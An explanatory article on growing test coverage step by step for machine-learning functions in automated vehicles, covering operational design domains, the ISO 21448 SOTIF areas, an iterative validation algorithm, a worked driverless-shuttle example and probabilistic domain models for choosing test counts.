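# Growing verification and validation coverage step by step for machine learning in open environments

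## Why testing in an open environment is never complete

Engineers use verification and validation to decide whether a technical system is fit for use. They verify the system by comparing it with its written specification, and validate it by checking whether the specified system is safe and serves its purpose in the real environment. For a machine-learning function that works in public surroundings, such as the pedestrian detector of an automated vehicle, this checking is never complete, because nobody can list in advance everything the function will encounter. Developers therefore test a limited part of the environment, release the system within that part, and extend both the tests and the permitted conditions as they learn more. They track this work by measuring coverage, the share of a listed set of items, such as weather conditions or traffic situations, that their tests have exercised.

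### Behaviour learned from examples

A conventional program's behaviour is written in its instructions, so if a car-park barrier opens for the wrong vehicles, a programmer can find the faulty condition and correct it. A pedestrian detector has no such condition because it uses a neural network, in effect a very large formula with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Its developers collect images in which people have marked every pedestrian, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the parameters until the network's output matches the marks as closely as possible. Grossmann, Wiesbrock and Motta (2021) point out in *Testing ML-based Systems* that the program code of such a model is generic and rather simple, so it usually has fewer errors than classical software. The failures come largely from the trained parameters, whose interactions people mostly cannot follow and can hardly test systematically.

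Suppose that the detector misses people in wheelchairs. The developers have no rule about wheelchairs to correct, so they can only add pictures of wheelchair users and train again. But retraining also changes parameters used to detect everyone else, and may make the detector worse at finding other people. According to Grossmann and colleagues, deep networks are so hard to repair locally that developers may have to rebuild a model completely. They add that a method that learns from samples always has some error rate, which training can reduce but not eliminate. A single missed pedestrian may therefore be one instance of an error rate the developers have already accepted, or the first sign that the detector overlooks a whole class of people, and nobody can tell which from one image.

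### The open context

In *Bounding the open context* (University of York, 2020), Simon Burton describes the surroundings of an automated vehicle as an open context, meaning an environment that nobody can fully specify at design time, either because it is too complex and unpredictable or because it keeps changing. Even if traffic never changed, it would be too varied to describe completely, and any complete description would start to go out of date on the day of release. Poddey, Brade and colleagues (2019) write in *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* that the possible characteristics and interactions are infinite in number, and that new ones can appear suddenly once the product is in use.

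Ordinary software can also have too many possible inputs to test. A routine that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ of them. But someone can write down exactly what the routine should do for every input, and can then reason from the code about the cases that no test has covered. Neither step is possible for the pedestrian detector, because its code contains no rules to reason from and no document defines what counts as a pedestrian in every posture, costume and light. Poddey and colleagues imagine an all-knowing observer who could draw the exact boundary between acceptable and unacceptable systems. Validation would then reduce to verification, because engineers would only need to check each system against that boundary. In an open context, they have only simplified descriptions of the world to check against, and a system can satisfy its specification perfectly and still do harm.

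For this reason Grossmann and colleagues expect validation to carry more of the weight. (Machine-learning practitioners use the same word for something else. Their "validation data" are the examples on which they tune a model's settings, which is part of building the model.)

### Domain, scenario and triggering condition

Developers can at least limit the conditions in which a system operates. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) defines the operational design domain (ODD) as the "specific conditions under which a given driving automation system is designed to function". These include places, times, weather and the vehicle's own speed. An ODD reduces what must be tested, but testing still cannot be complete, because even a dry street in one town, at noon and at walking pace, contains more than anyone can list.

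Engineers describe scenarios within the domain. ISO distinguishes a scene, which is a snapshot of the surroundings, from a scenario, which links several scenes in time through actions and events. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) gives the example of an automated vehicle approaching a row of parked vehicles where a pedestrian is present. The hazard is possible injury to the pedestrian. The scenario becomes hazardous if the vehicle behaves hazardously, for instance by failing to slow down.

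A triggering condition is a condition in a scenario that makes a system behave hazardously even though none of its parts is broken. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The camera and computer both work as built, but the system has a limited ability to tell signs from vehicles, and the circumstances around the sign expose that limitation.

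Volvo's encounter with kangaroos is a well-known case. The company had developed its detection of large animals in Sweden, with moose. When its engineers took the cars to Australia, as The Drive reported, the hopping of the kangaroos upset the estimate of distance, so that an animal seemed to rush towards the car and away again. The report traces the error to a two-dimensional model for tracking animals. Simple geometry produces the same effect, though Volvo's method may have differed in detail. A single camera yields a direction and no distance. One can recover the distance by assuming that the animal's feet are on flat ground, and by calculating where the line of sight through the feet meets the road. Let the camera sit at height *h*, and let the feet be at height *z* above the road at a true distance *d*. The calculated distance is then

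*d* × *h* / (*h* − *z*).

A moose's height above the ground, *z*, stays close to zero, so the estimated distance is right. When a kangaroo is half a metre off the ground and 30 metres from a camera mounted at 1.5 metres, the estimate is 45 metres. It returns to 30 metres when the kangaroo lands.

More testing on moose would not have revealed this problem, because moose always satisfied the hidden assumption. The Swedish tests did not include the animal most often involved in collisions in the new domain. SiliconANGLE (2017) cites an Australian insurer's analysis of about 19,000 collisions with animals, nine out of ten of which involved kangaroos. Kangaroos are also difficult to detect because their shape differs distinctly when they sit, stand and move, as Volvo's David Pickett explained in a report by Trevor Mogg for Digital Trends. Volvo's engineers had been working near Canberra for 18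 months by then, and they found the problem because they investigated conditions there before selling anything. All this comes from press interviews, without published error rates, so the case is good evidence of how a gap can arise, but not of how often.

### Coverage and its list

A hypothetical driverless shuttle can illustrate coverage. It carries passengers at low speed through a town centre and uses a machine-learning function to find pedestrians in its camera images. Real vehicles of this class exist, and HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023) advised the British Department for Transport on how to approve them. The report recommended against a prescriptive scheme, partly because there was no standard method of assuring the vehicles' safety. It proposed instead that the regulator should receive a reasoned safety case for each system.

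The shuttle's developers describe what the detector may meet by six factors.

| Factor | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Time of day | day, dusk, night | 3 |
| Weather | clear, rain, fog, snow | 4 |
| Occlusion (how much of the person something hides) | none, partial, heavy | 3 |
| Pedestrian type | adult, child, wheelchair user, person with a pram | 4 |
| Distance | near, middle, far | 3 |
| Background | open road, parked vehicles, crowd | 3 |

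The table holds 20 values, which give 3 × 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 combinations. If *L* is the list of items and *T* the set of items that the tests have exercised, coverage is the ratio

*C* = |*T* ∩ *L*| / |*L*|,

where the bars stand for the number of items in a set. There are several ways to draw up *L* from the same table, and the choice matters a good deal: four well-chosen tests can touch all 20 values, for a coverage of 100%, while they exercise four of the 1,296 combinations, or 0.3%. The ratio also counts only what the developers have tried. A test that the detector failed raises *C* just as much as one that it passed.

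The figure's more serious weakness is that it covers only the factors somebody put on the list. Even if the developers test all 1,296 combinations and the detector finds every pedestrian, their 100% gives no information about clothing, because the table has no row for it.

Pedestrians' clothing is probably one of the conditions that tests should cover. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three 2023 car models at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing the road in the dark. They varied the street lighting and dressed the dummy in black, in white, in a reflective jacket, or in black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. Such strips help human drivers recognise a walking person, but neither the Honda CR-V nor the Mazda CX-5 slowed down in any run with them. On a crossing lit to the level that US authorities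 recommend, the Mazda slowed by 84% on average for the dummy in plain black, but did not slow when the strips were added. The Subaru Forester stopped in time in every run but one.

The study is small, with three vehicles and at most three runs for each condition, and the strips were on black cloth, whereas road workers wear them on fluorescent material. *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), from the American motorists' association AAA, makes the result harder to dismiss as an effect of the outfit, because it covers tests with proper high-visibility clothing. The clothing did no harm by day, but at night the responses ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, depending on the car. The triggering condition is therefore a combination of clothing, darkness and a particular system, and a test of clothing in daylight would have missed it.

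Clothing had stayed off the list because the standard test does not vary it. The dummies used by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body that rates cars, wear black shirts and blue trousers, according to its *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). Kidd and Spivey suspect that uniform dummies may even encourage manufacturers to design narrowly for them. This is a plausible conjecture, and it would mean that a fixed list helps to produce weaknesses as well as overlooking them.

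The developers also can't copy a complete list of environmental factors from somebody else, because which factors matter depends on the system. For example, Poddey and colleagues note that metal structures may matter a great deal to a vehicle that relies on radar, while heat radiation may be irrelevant until someone fits a thermal sensor.

If the shuttle's developers read these studies and add clothing as a seventh factor with four values, the list grows to 5,184 combinations. Coverage falls from 100% to 25%, since the dummy wore plain black in all their earlier tests. The detector is the same and no test results have been lost, but the developers now know about another factor to test. A coverage figure that only rises may therefore be a bad sign, because it suggests that nobody is adding to the list.

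### The four areas of SOTIF

ISO 21448 is a road-vehicle standard for hazards of this kind. It covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from weaknesses in what engineers specified or in what the system can do. An older series, ISO 26262, covers broken parts and programming faults. ISO says the newer standard is particularly relevant to functions that use machine learning. A second edition of ISO 21448 is in preparation and reached the working draft stage in July 2026, according to ISO's catalogue entry for *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2026).

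The standard sorts scenarios by two distinctions: whether the developers know of them, and whether the system behaves hazardously in them.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The aim is to shrink areas 2 and 3, which call for different work. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes how a scenario moves between areas. When a simulated run violates a safety limit in a layout that nobody had considered, it reveals an unknown hazardous scenario. Engineers record the scenario, which moves it from area 3 to area 2. They then develop a remedy and show that the remaining risk is acceptable, which moves it to area 1. The remedy may be a better detector or a restriction of the function, such as keeping a shuttle in its depot when there is fog. In Australia, the problem of kangaroos moved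 from area 3 to area 2 for Volvo, whose local managing director told reporters in 2017 that the company would solve it by 2020.

A successful search therefore makes area 2 larger for a while. Changes to the system or its environment can also create unsafe scenarios. A retrained detector may fail where the previous one succeeded, and a new kind of vehicle or clothing on the streets can add to area 3 even if the shuttle itself has not changed.

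Engineers can list the known hazardous scenarios of area 2 and measure what share of them they have tested, but they cannot do this for area 3 because its scenarios are unknown. ISO 21448 therefore sets different demands for the two areas, which *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) summarises. For known scenarios, developers must evaluate the system's behaviour, with the emphasis on verification. For unknown scenarios, they must demonstrate that the residual risk, the risk of harm that remains after testing and protective measures, meets a criterion fixed beforehand. They must also monitor the system in the field after release. Demonstrating that the residual risk meets the criterion is the hardest of these demands, because it requires a statement about situations that nobody has yet thought of.

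### Two questions

In the University of York post, Burton advises developers to begin with a restricted set of scenarios that they can handle with high confidence, and to widen the domain as continued validation justifies it. Each widening is an increment, a step in which developers extend the permitted domain, the function or the body of evidence, and renew their coverage claim. In a coverage claim, they state what they have tested, against which list, with what result and with what confidence. For the shuttle, an early claim might cover only dry days, and a later one might add rain and dusk.

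Such a process raises two questions. How can coverage grow when the list that defines it is unfinished? And at each increment, how can developers justify claiming that they have tested enough for the upcoming release?

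## The iterative process, step by step

To extend a list of test items, developers need a routine for finding what is missing from it. Poddey and colleagues, who worked at the German car-parts supplier Bosch, set out such a routine as an algorithm for developing and validating a system in rounds. The algorithm follows from their explanation of how a thoroughly tested system can still be wrong.

### Purpose, context and realisation

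They describe a system by its purpose, its context and its realisation, which is what engineers build. In their example, the purpose is automated driving on a motorway and the context is German motorways by day. They call the three together the validation triangle, because nobody can settle one without the other two. For instance, the choice of sensor affects which features of the surroundings matter. Every level of the design has its own triangle, so the pedestrian detector has its own purpose and context inside the vehicle.

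Nobody can completely state the context, the purpose or the realisation. The context is open. The purpose is partly unspoken. A town council may write down that the shuttle must stop for people in its path, but take for granted that it will not wait ten minutes for two people chatting at the kerb. People can usually say what they expect in a particular situation, but they cannot think of every situation beforehand. Even the builders of a complex system know the realisation only approximately, because the system's behaviour emerges from the interaction of its components.

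Poddey and colleagues therefore call a system valid if it carries no unreasonable risk, even if it isn't perfect. Such a system may still cause small losses, such as a needless stop, but no unacceptable ones. Which losses are acceptable depends on society's expectations and can change.

### The deductive gap

Developers cannot work on the real town, so they work on descriptions of it. They turn an idea into requirements, the requirements into a specification, and the specification into training data and code. Each new description matches the one before only under certain assumptions. If an assumption is false, what the developers believe they have built differs from what they needed. Poddey and colleagues call this difference a deductive gap. *Formalisation and algorithmic approach to the automated driving validation problem* (2019), a shorter conference paper on the same work, describes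 the algorithm's main goal as searching for violated assumptions.

Suppose the shuttle estimates distance with a single camera, and its developers assume the lowest visible point of a person touches the road. This is nearly always true, but not when someone wheels a low crate across the street and it hides the bottom 30 centimetres of their legs. By the formula from the kangaroo example, a camera mounted at 1.5 metres then overestimates the distance by a quarter (1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25), so a person 8 metres away seems to be 10 metres away. The software is working as specified, and unlike a random hardware fault, the error recurs every time the situation does.

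The developers might test the distance estimate and still not notice the problem, because they build simulated pedestrians from the same idea of a pedestrian that they used in the design. They put a parked car in front of one half of the body to cover "partial occlusion". The visible leg still reaches the road, so the estimate is right and the test passes. More runs in the same simulator would only make them more confident. Poddey and colleagues call this a misleading argument and consider it much more harmful than missing evidence. That seems right, because a false pass gives developers a reason to stop looking, while a gap in the test results shows them that they have work to do.

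Later design steps will not repair the omission either. Programmers who work only from the requirements have no reason to think of hidden feet if the requirements don't mention them. Somebody has to return to the level where the case was left out and redesign from there.

### Errors that tests can and cannot find

Poddey and colleagues compare what the developers expect of a system with what it really does and with what is acceptable. Their full diagram has eleven areas, five of which concern possibilities that the finished system never reaches. The other six describe its actual behaviour. (Their numbering has nothing to do with the four areas of SOTIF.)

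| Area | Behaves as expected? | Acceptable? | Monitor for the deviation? | What reveals the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | – | there is none |
| 2 | yes | no | – | tests based on the developers' model |
| 3 | no | yes, by chance | yes | the monitor |
| 4 | no | no | yes | the monitor, possibly before any harm |
| 5 | no | no | no | unacceptable harm |
| 6 | no | yes, by chance | no | nothing; tests seem to confirm the model |

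In an area 2 error, the shuttle might brake exactly as its developers calculated, but a child can step out from between parked vehicles closer to the shuttle than its braking distance. The developers have listed this scenario, and testing it exposes the problem.

Tests of this kind do not reach areas 3 to 6, because the developers' model is wrong there. For areas 3 and 4, developers need an assumption monitor, a measurement that shows when an assumption no longer holds. Poddey and colleagues want monitors to be independent of the model. The shuttle could carry a laser scanner, which measures distance by timing reflected light and needs no assumption about feet. A second camera with the same software would fail in the same way and raise no alarm.

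Area 6 is the most treacherous, as a little arithmetic shows. Let the shuttle travel at 5 metres per second (18 km/h) and brake when the estimated distance to a person falls to 8 metres. For the person with the crate, the true distance is then 6.4 metres. If the brakes respond after half a second and slow the shuttle by 4 m/s² on a dry road, it needs

5 × 0.5 + 5² / (2 × 4) = 5.6 metres

to stop. It stops in time, and nobody learns that the estimate was wrong. On a wet road that allows only 2.5 m/s², it needs 7.5 metres. That is still enough for an ordinary pedestrian at 8 metres, but the shuttle hits the person with the crate at about 8 km/h. The error was there all along, and by permitting rain the developers moved it from area 6 to area 5 without touching the software. Poddey and colleagues themselves worry about a different change, a shift in the losses that society tolerates, but an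 extension of the domain can have the same effect. Developers who extend a domain therefore have to re-examine the assumptions behind the old one, as well as testing the new conditions.

The paper's table lists unacceptable harm as the only way to discover an error in area 5, which is probably too strict. Elsewhere, the paper describes real-world observation, including on test tracks, as the only means of addressing areas 5 and 6, and a near miss with a safety driver on board can reveal such an error before it injures anyone.

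### The algorithm

The algorithm starts from the product idea. Leaving out the notation, developers take these steps:

1. They state the overall goal and set quality criteria for the evidence.
2. They draw up a first model of purpose, context and realisation, and write down the assumptions behind it.
3. They list the unacceptable losses, and derive constraints that keep the system away from states that could lead to them.
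4. They derive monitors for the assumptions and for the constraints.
5. They plan a response to each alarm, either a recovery to normal operation or a reduced function, such as a safe stop.
6. They refine the criteria if necessary, then collect evidence that the model, the lists, the monitors and the responses are good enough, and improve it until it meets the criteria.
7. They check every element against the assumptions that have come up along the way, and repeat this until no new one appears.

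They then refine the design to the next level of detail and go through the same work for the refined version.

The assumptions and the constraints form a double barrier. If all the assumptions hold, the reasoning about safe operation is sound. If one fails, a constraint that the system still enforces can prevent a loss. For the shuttle, one constraint might be that it never drives too fast to stop within the distance at which it reliably detects people.

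What the developers would really like to know is whether their model matches the system's true behaviour closely enough, and whether that behaviour is acceptable. They have no direct access to either fact, so Poddey and colleagues substitute a condition that people can check:

for every design level *i*, the evidence *E*ᵢ meets the quality criteria *Q*ᵢ.

This substitution makes the method workable, but it can also make the method fail, because evidence can meet weak criteria while the system remains dangerous. The last step has a similar limit, since an empty list of new assumptions means only that the developers have thought of no more. The algorithm prescribes only a "conscientious process" for finding assumptions, so two competent teams working on the same shuttle could stop at different points.

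If the evidence does not meet the criteria, or the developers find no design consistent with a new assumption, they look for an alternative at the same level. If there is none, they step back one level at a time. Each step back creates a lot of work because they can usually reuse only part of their earlier validation results. This is a good reason to validate early design decisions before building on them.

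### Two related cycles

Simon Burton and Richard Hawkins organize similar work into a cycle of domain analysis, system design, and verification and validation. The University of York's announcement of their report, *Staying safe in an uncertain world* (2020), identifies Burton as director of vehicle systems safety at Bosch. The two accounts therefore support each other less than they would if they came from unconnected groups.

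A more detailed cycle builds on the V-model, a traditional development process in which engineers work down one side of a V from requirements to components, then up the other side through the tests. *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) turns the V into a loop and adds separate steps for data. Developers first define the system's ODD, then derive from it a domain for the particular function, and then translate that into a domain for the data. They specify which data to generate before generating them, as a separate step, so that they can later tell whether a problem lies in the specification or in how it was carried out.

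Developers evaluate the finished system in five stages. They test it first on simulated data and then on real recordings, both held back from training. In the third stage, silent testing, the system runs in real surroundings but its output has no effect. Its output takes effect in the last two stages, first on a proving ground and then in field operation. After release, the developers monitor the system and return to the ODD when they find a deficiency.

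The rules for failed evaluations are the most useful addition. Suppose the detector misses a wheelchair user at dusk. If the data specification includes such people but the simulator produced none, the developers correct the data set. If only the broader data domain includes them, the developers revise the specification. If the data domain omits them too, the developers revise it and everything that follows from it. Ullrich and colleagues give similar rules for faults in the network's architecture. With these rules, developers can trace a failure to a specific level, whereas the Bosch algorithm has them search upwards.

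The order of the evaluations matters for the misleading argument. In the first two, the developers test on data that they generated or collected to their own specification, so a person with hidden feet can be missing from the training data, the simulated tests and the real recordings. Silent testing is the first stage in which the system encounters whatever happens to be on the street.

### What an increment may change

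None of these schemes defines an increment precisely, but combining their elements gives a definition. Developers start an increment by choosing one extension: a larger domain, a changed function or more evidence. If they retrain the detector and add rain to the domain in the same step, a new failure could come from either change. When rain requires retraining, they can first qualify the new detector in the old domain, then extend the domain in a second increment.

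While they collect the evidence, they freeze the version of the system under test and keep the test examples out of training. They can still add to the lists of items and assumptions, because finding new ones is part of the work.

The quality criteria need a stricter rule than the Bosch algorithm provides. Poddey and colleagues let developers revise the criteria when a new assumption appears, which is reasonable because the assumption may need its own criterion. But this would also let a team relax a criterion that its detector has just failed. Developers can prevent this by only adding or tightening criteria within an increment. To relax one, they close the increment as failed and justify the change in the next.

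An increment succeeds when the evidence meets the criteria at every level and the developers have checked every new assumption. They then renew the coverage claim and release the extension. If the increment fails or misses its deadline, the old limits stay in force. Even a successful result is provisional, because performance in service may differ from what the developers predicted. According to Ullrich and colleagues, the robotaxi company Waymo treats its acceptance criteria as predictions until the vehicles are in service, and then assesses performance retrospectively.

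The developers also need a record of what changed. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) proposes developing a vehicle's safety argument through a series of revisions, in which engineers replace placeholders with concrete content, add missing parts or remove irrelevant ones. Removals need particular scrutiny, because a team can raise its coverage by deleting an untested item from its list without testing anything.

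### One cycle with the shuttle

Suppose the shuttle already runs on dry days, and the developers have tested all 432 combinations in this domain, including those for clothing. They now want to add daytime rain, which doubles the number of combinations to 864 and reduces their coverage to 50%. They freeze the detector and require it to report every test pedestrian by the time the shuttle is 8 metres away.

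The developers then review their assumptions. The laser scanner has been running as a monitor on dry days, and several times its readings differed from the camera's by about a quarter. The pictures show people with crates and low trolleys. None of these encounters was dangerous, and without the scanner the error would have stayed in area 6. The developers add "lower legs hidden" as a fourth kind of occlusion, which raises the number of combinations to 1,152 and lowers coverage to 37.5%.

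In response to the alarm, they let the shuttle use the shorter of the two distances. This adds the assumption that the scanner works in rain, but raindrops can scatter its light. So they repeat the process and limit the speed in rain to 16 km/h, at which the shuttle stops within 6.2 metres on the wet road. It now stops before reaching the person with the crate even if the scanner fails and the camera overestimates the distance by a quarter.

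The developers test the remaining 720 combinations. The detector meets the criterion in light rain, but in heavy rain it often detects people too late, and a shuttle slow enough to compensate would be of little use. The developers find no consistent solution at this level, so they return to the definition of the domain and exclude rain above a set intensity. They add a rain gauge as another monitor, and the shuttle returns to its depot when the rain exceeds the limit. They keep the heavy-rain results for a later attempt but leave them out of the claim, which covers dry days and light rain at the reduced speed.

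### What the criteria leave open

This example didn't specify how many times the developers should repeat each test. Suppose that in one combination the detector misses one pedestrian in ten, and that the misses are independent. If the developers run that test three times, the probability that it passes every time is 0.9³, or 73%. If they run it 30 times, the probability is 4%. A team that chose three runs and a team that chose 30 would both have followed the algorithm correctly, and their coverage figures would be identical.

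Poddey and colleagues acknowledge the gap. They prescribe no numerical stopping rule, and they say that deriving quality criteria is complex because the criteria depend on what society expects. They also wrote in 2019 that no unified theory existed for combining statistical evidence with evidence from systematic analysis. A developer with 10,000 simulated runs, a proving-ground test and a written analysis of assumptions therefore gets no rule from them for deciding whether the three together are enough. Ullrich and colleagues deliberately leave out the acceptance criteria so that engineers in different fields can supply their own through the safety argument.

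There is also little practical evidence for either scheme. The Bosch paper does not apply its algorithm to an actual product, and it says that managing so many interrelated assumptions and pieces of evidence would need tools well beyond the state of the art. Ullrich and colleagues illustrate their model with an academic sketch of motorway driving. Neither paper measures whether teams that follow the process find more errors than teams that do not, so the case for both schemes rests on their reasoning.

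## Describing the operating domain so that coverage can be counted

Developers need a list of what to test before they can decide how often to repeat each test. To make it, they choose the properties of the environment that matter, divide each property into a limited number of values, and treat all situations with the same values as one item. This gives them a finite description of the town centre, although it doesn't reduce the variety of situations there.

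### Taxonomies and ontologies

The shuttle's developers invented their own factors, but they could have started from ISO 34503, a standard that sets out a taxonomy for describing an ODD (ISO, 2023). The taxonomy has three branches. The first covers scenery, meaning things that stay in place, such as junctions, lane markings and traffic lights. The second covers environmental conditions, including weather, light and data connections, and the third covers road users and the vehicle itself. Within these branches, developers write statements that include a condition, exclude it, or allow it only in certain circumstances. They must define the boundaries objectively, so "light rain" might become "up to 2.5 mm per hour, at no more than 16 km/h".

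ISO separates the ODD from the target operational domain, the conditions in the place where the vehicle will run. Heavy rain, for example, belongs to the town's target domain but not to the shuttle's ODD. According to the standard, no practical ODD definition covers everything that can occur in the target domain.

The standard leaves the level of detail to its users. *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (2024) takes a coarse approach and assumes that a vehicle that can drive on a type of road can also handle the markings, signs and surfaces usual there. This makes vehicles easier to compare, but testers have to check whether the assumption holds. The headings also depend on the kind of vehicle. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) reports that Rødseth and colleagues drew up a separate taxonomy for autonomous ships.

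An ontology adds relations to the headings, so it lists things, their attributes and how they affect each other. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car whose smallest turning radius depends on its speed. Software can use these relations to reject impossible test cases, such as a pedestrian hidden by a parked vehicle on a street with no vehicles.

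The classes must form a partition for coverage to be counted, which means that every situation belongs to exactly one class. The shuttle's table doesn't meet this requirement, because a child in a wheelchair fits two values of "pedestrian type" and a scene with two pedestrians has no single value. The developers can fix the table by separating age from equipment and by counting encounters with individual pedestrians instead of whole scenes.

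### From a sentence to a test

A list of conditions does not describe what happens, so engineers combine it with behaviours. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) crosses the parameters of an ODD with 21 driving behaviours to produce families of scenarios. Engineers then refine each scenario through four levels.

| Level | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | plain words | A pedestrian steps out from between parked vehicles in the rain |
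| Abstract | formal relations that software can read | pedestrian behind vehicle; vehicle beside lane; pedestrian enters lane; rain |
| Logical | ranges of values | walking speed 0.5–2.5 m/s; distance to shuttle 4–20 m; rain 0.1–2.5 mm/h |
| Concrete | single values | 1.4 m/s; 11 m; 1 mm/h |

One logical scenario contains infinitely many concrete ones, because a distance can take any value in its range. To count coverage, developers have to divide the ranges into bands, and where they put the boundaries matters. On a dry road, the shuttle needs 5.6 metres to stop from 18 km/h. A band from 4 to 8 metres would include both collisions the shuttle can avoid and collisions it cannot, so a single test at 7 metres would count as covering both.

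### How fine the classes should be

A class is fine enough when the function behaves uniformly within it. Testers of conventional software divide the inputs until any two tests from the same class are equally suited to revealing a given error. A learned function always has some scattered failures, so Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, applies the rule to failure rates, and developers should divide a class until the rate is likely to be the same throughout it.

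Suppose the detector misses 10 of 200 adults at night, a rate of 5%. The developers sort the tests by clothing and find 2 misses among 180 people in plain clothes (about 1%) and 8 among 20 people with reflective strips (40%). The average describes neither group, so the class needs to be split. This comparison also helps testers interpret a single failure. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024), an earlier paper by Wiesbrock and Jürgen Grossmann, starts from the hypothesis that testers cannot directly treat a failed test of a learned system as a bug to correct. That is reasonable when misses are scattered evenly through a class, but 8 misses in 20 point to a triggering condition.

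Wiesbrock admits that hardly anyone can carry out this refinement systematically with realistic resources, and advises developers to model the domain as finely as possible. The number of tests they need depends on what they want to know. With clothing included, the shuttle's list has 5,184 combinations, so testing each one 30 times would take 155,520 tests. Developers who only want the overall failure rate can draw tests at random, and the number they need does not grow with the number of classes. But a random sample leaves many rare classes without any tests.

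It is also hard to know where to draw the boundaries between classes, because people choose classes that make sense to them, while a network may rely on quite different features. For instance, the list separates children from adults, but a child 1.10 metres tall at 20 metres has the same height in the image as a 1.76-metre adult at 32 metres. If the detector depends mainly on height in pixels, these two classes are effectively one, while the class "adult, far" may contain both easy and nearly impossible cases. The reflective strips in Kidd and Spivey's tests are a real example of this mismatch.

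Developers can respond by adding factors that people wouldn't normally use to describe a pedestrian, such as height in pixels or contrast with the background, and checking whether the misses cluster at particular values. They cannot remove the mismatch entirely, because some changes that affect a network are invisible to people. Researchers have made a network classify a panda as a gibbon by altering the picture so slightly that people see no difference, and no description in ordinary words will separate those two pictures. The uniformity rule also applies to only one version of the detector at a time, because retraining can make the detector's behavior uneven within a class where it used to be uniform.

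### Why frequencies matter

Even a perfect partition doesn't determine how well the system works in use. Wiesbrock shows this with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its developer promises a customer in Germany that it will classify 90% of pictures correctly, and two testers check the promise with 1,000 pictures each.

| Test set | Dogs | Cats | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
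| First tester | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| Second tester | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| German proportions | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

The first tester would accept the system and the second would reject it, although both covered every class and neither made a mistake in measuring. They lacked representativeness, the property that test cases occur in the proportions in which the system will meet them. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the accuracy there is

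3/7 × 85% + 4/7 × 95% = 90.7%.

Either tester could have reached this figure by weighting the results. In the first test set, dogs make up 10% of the pictures instead of 43%, so each dog picture has to count 4.3 times. But this magnifies chance fluctuations among the 100 dog pictures. The standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation, is about 1.6 percentage points after weighting, compared with 0.9 for a sample of 1,000 in the right proportions. Since the true accuracy is only 0.7 points above the promised accuracy, even the representative sample is too small to prove that the system meets it.

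### Ontologies with probabilities

For a street or a railway line, nobody can look up the frequency of every class. The shuttle's 5,184 classes would need 5,183 separate probabilities (the last follows because they add up to 1). Wiesbrock's solution is a probabilistically extended ontology (PEON), which assigns a probability to every class. Its developers enter much less information, and algorithms calculate the rest.

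They begin with marginal probabilities, which are how often each value occurs regardless of the other factors. The shuttle's seven factors have 24 values and need only 17 such numbers. Many are available from public statistics, and some follow a known distribution. Wind speeds in Germany, for example, follow a Weibull distribution, so software can calculate how often "strong wind" occurs from its limits in metres per second, and recalculate if someone changes the limits.

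The next step is to describe the dependencies between factors. A logical dependency rules out a combination, such as snow in warm weather. Suppose it is cold 30% of the time and snows 10% of the time. If cold and snow were independent, 7% of the test cases would contain snow in warm weather. With the rule, snow falls only in the cold, so 10% of the cases are cold with snow, 20% are cold without snow, and 70% are warm without snow.

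A functional dependency describes a tendency. Temperature, for instance, roughly follows a curve *F*(*t*) that rises until midday and then falls. Many joint distributions of temperature and time have the same marginals, and the algorithm chooses the one that stays closest to the curve, by minimising

∑ |*T* − *F*(*t*)| × *p*(*T*, *t*),

the average distance between the temperature *T* and the value that the curve predicts for time *t*. Mathematicians call this an optimal transport problem. The result is usually too neat, because real temperatures vary at any given hour. Developers can therefore add noise, which shifts some of the probability to neighbouring classes. A parameter β sets the amount, from the sharpest possible relation down to complete independence, and the algorithm rescales the table until its marginals are correct again. If the developers have field data, they can choose β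 to match the correlation in the data.

Finally, software sorts the factors so that each comes after those it depends on, and calculates the probability of each value given the earlier ones. The result is a Bayesian network, a chain of conditional probabilities from which a computer can draw random cases. The computer might draw the season first, then the time of day, the temperature and the rainfall.

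The stated dependencies can determine whether a system passes. Suppose 20% of the shuttle's encounters happen at night and 5% involve reflective clothing. With these same marginals, the two conditions coincide in 1% of encounters if they are independent, but in 5% if people wear such clothing only after dark. If the detector misses half the people in this combination and 0.5% of everyone else, its overall miss rate is just under 1% in the first case and 3% in the second. Developers with a limit of 1% would release the detector under the first assumption and reject it under the second, so they should find out when people in the town wear reflective clothing.

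### Drawing tests and deciding when to stop

Each draw from the network gives an abstract test case, such as "night, rain, adult, fast vehicle". The computer then picks concrete values uniformly at random from the underlying ranges, so "fast", defined as 50 to 150 km/h, might become 87 km/h. This is harmless if the failure rate is uniform within the class, but if it isn't, and most vehicles in the class travel at 60 km/h, the tests misrepresent the domain again.

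Because the cases are random draws, ordinary statistics gives the number of tests. To estimate the failure rate to within ±*d*, Wiesbrock's first formula requires

*n* ≥ (*z* / *d*)² × *p̂*

tests, where *p̂* is the observed failure rate and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The system passes if *p̂* is below *p*₀ − *d*, where *p*₀ is the highest acceptable rate. With a limit of 1%, an observed rate of 0.5% and *d* = 0.3%, this takes about 2,130 tests.

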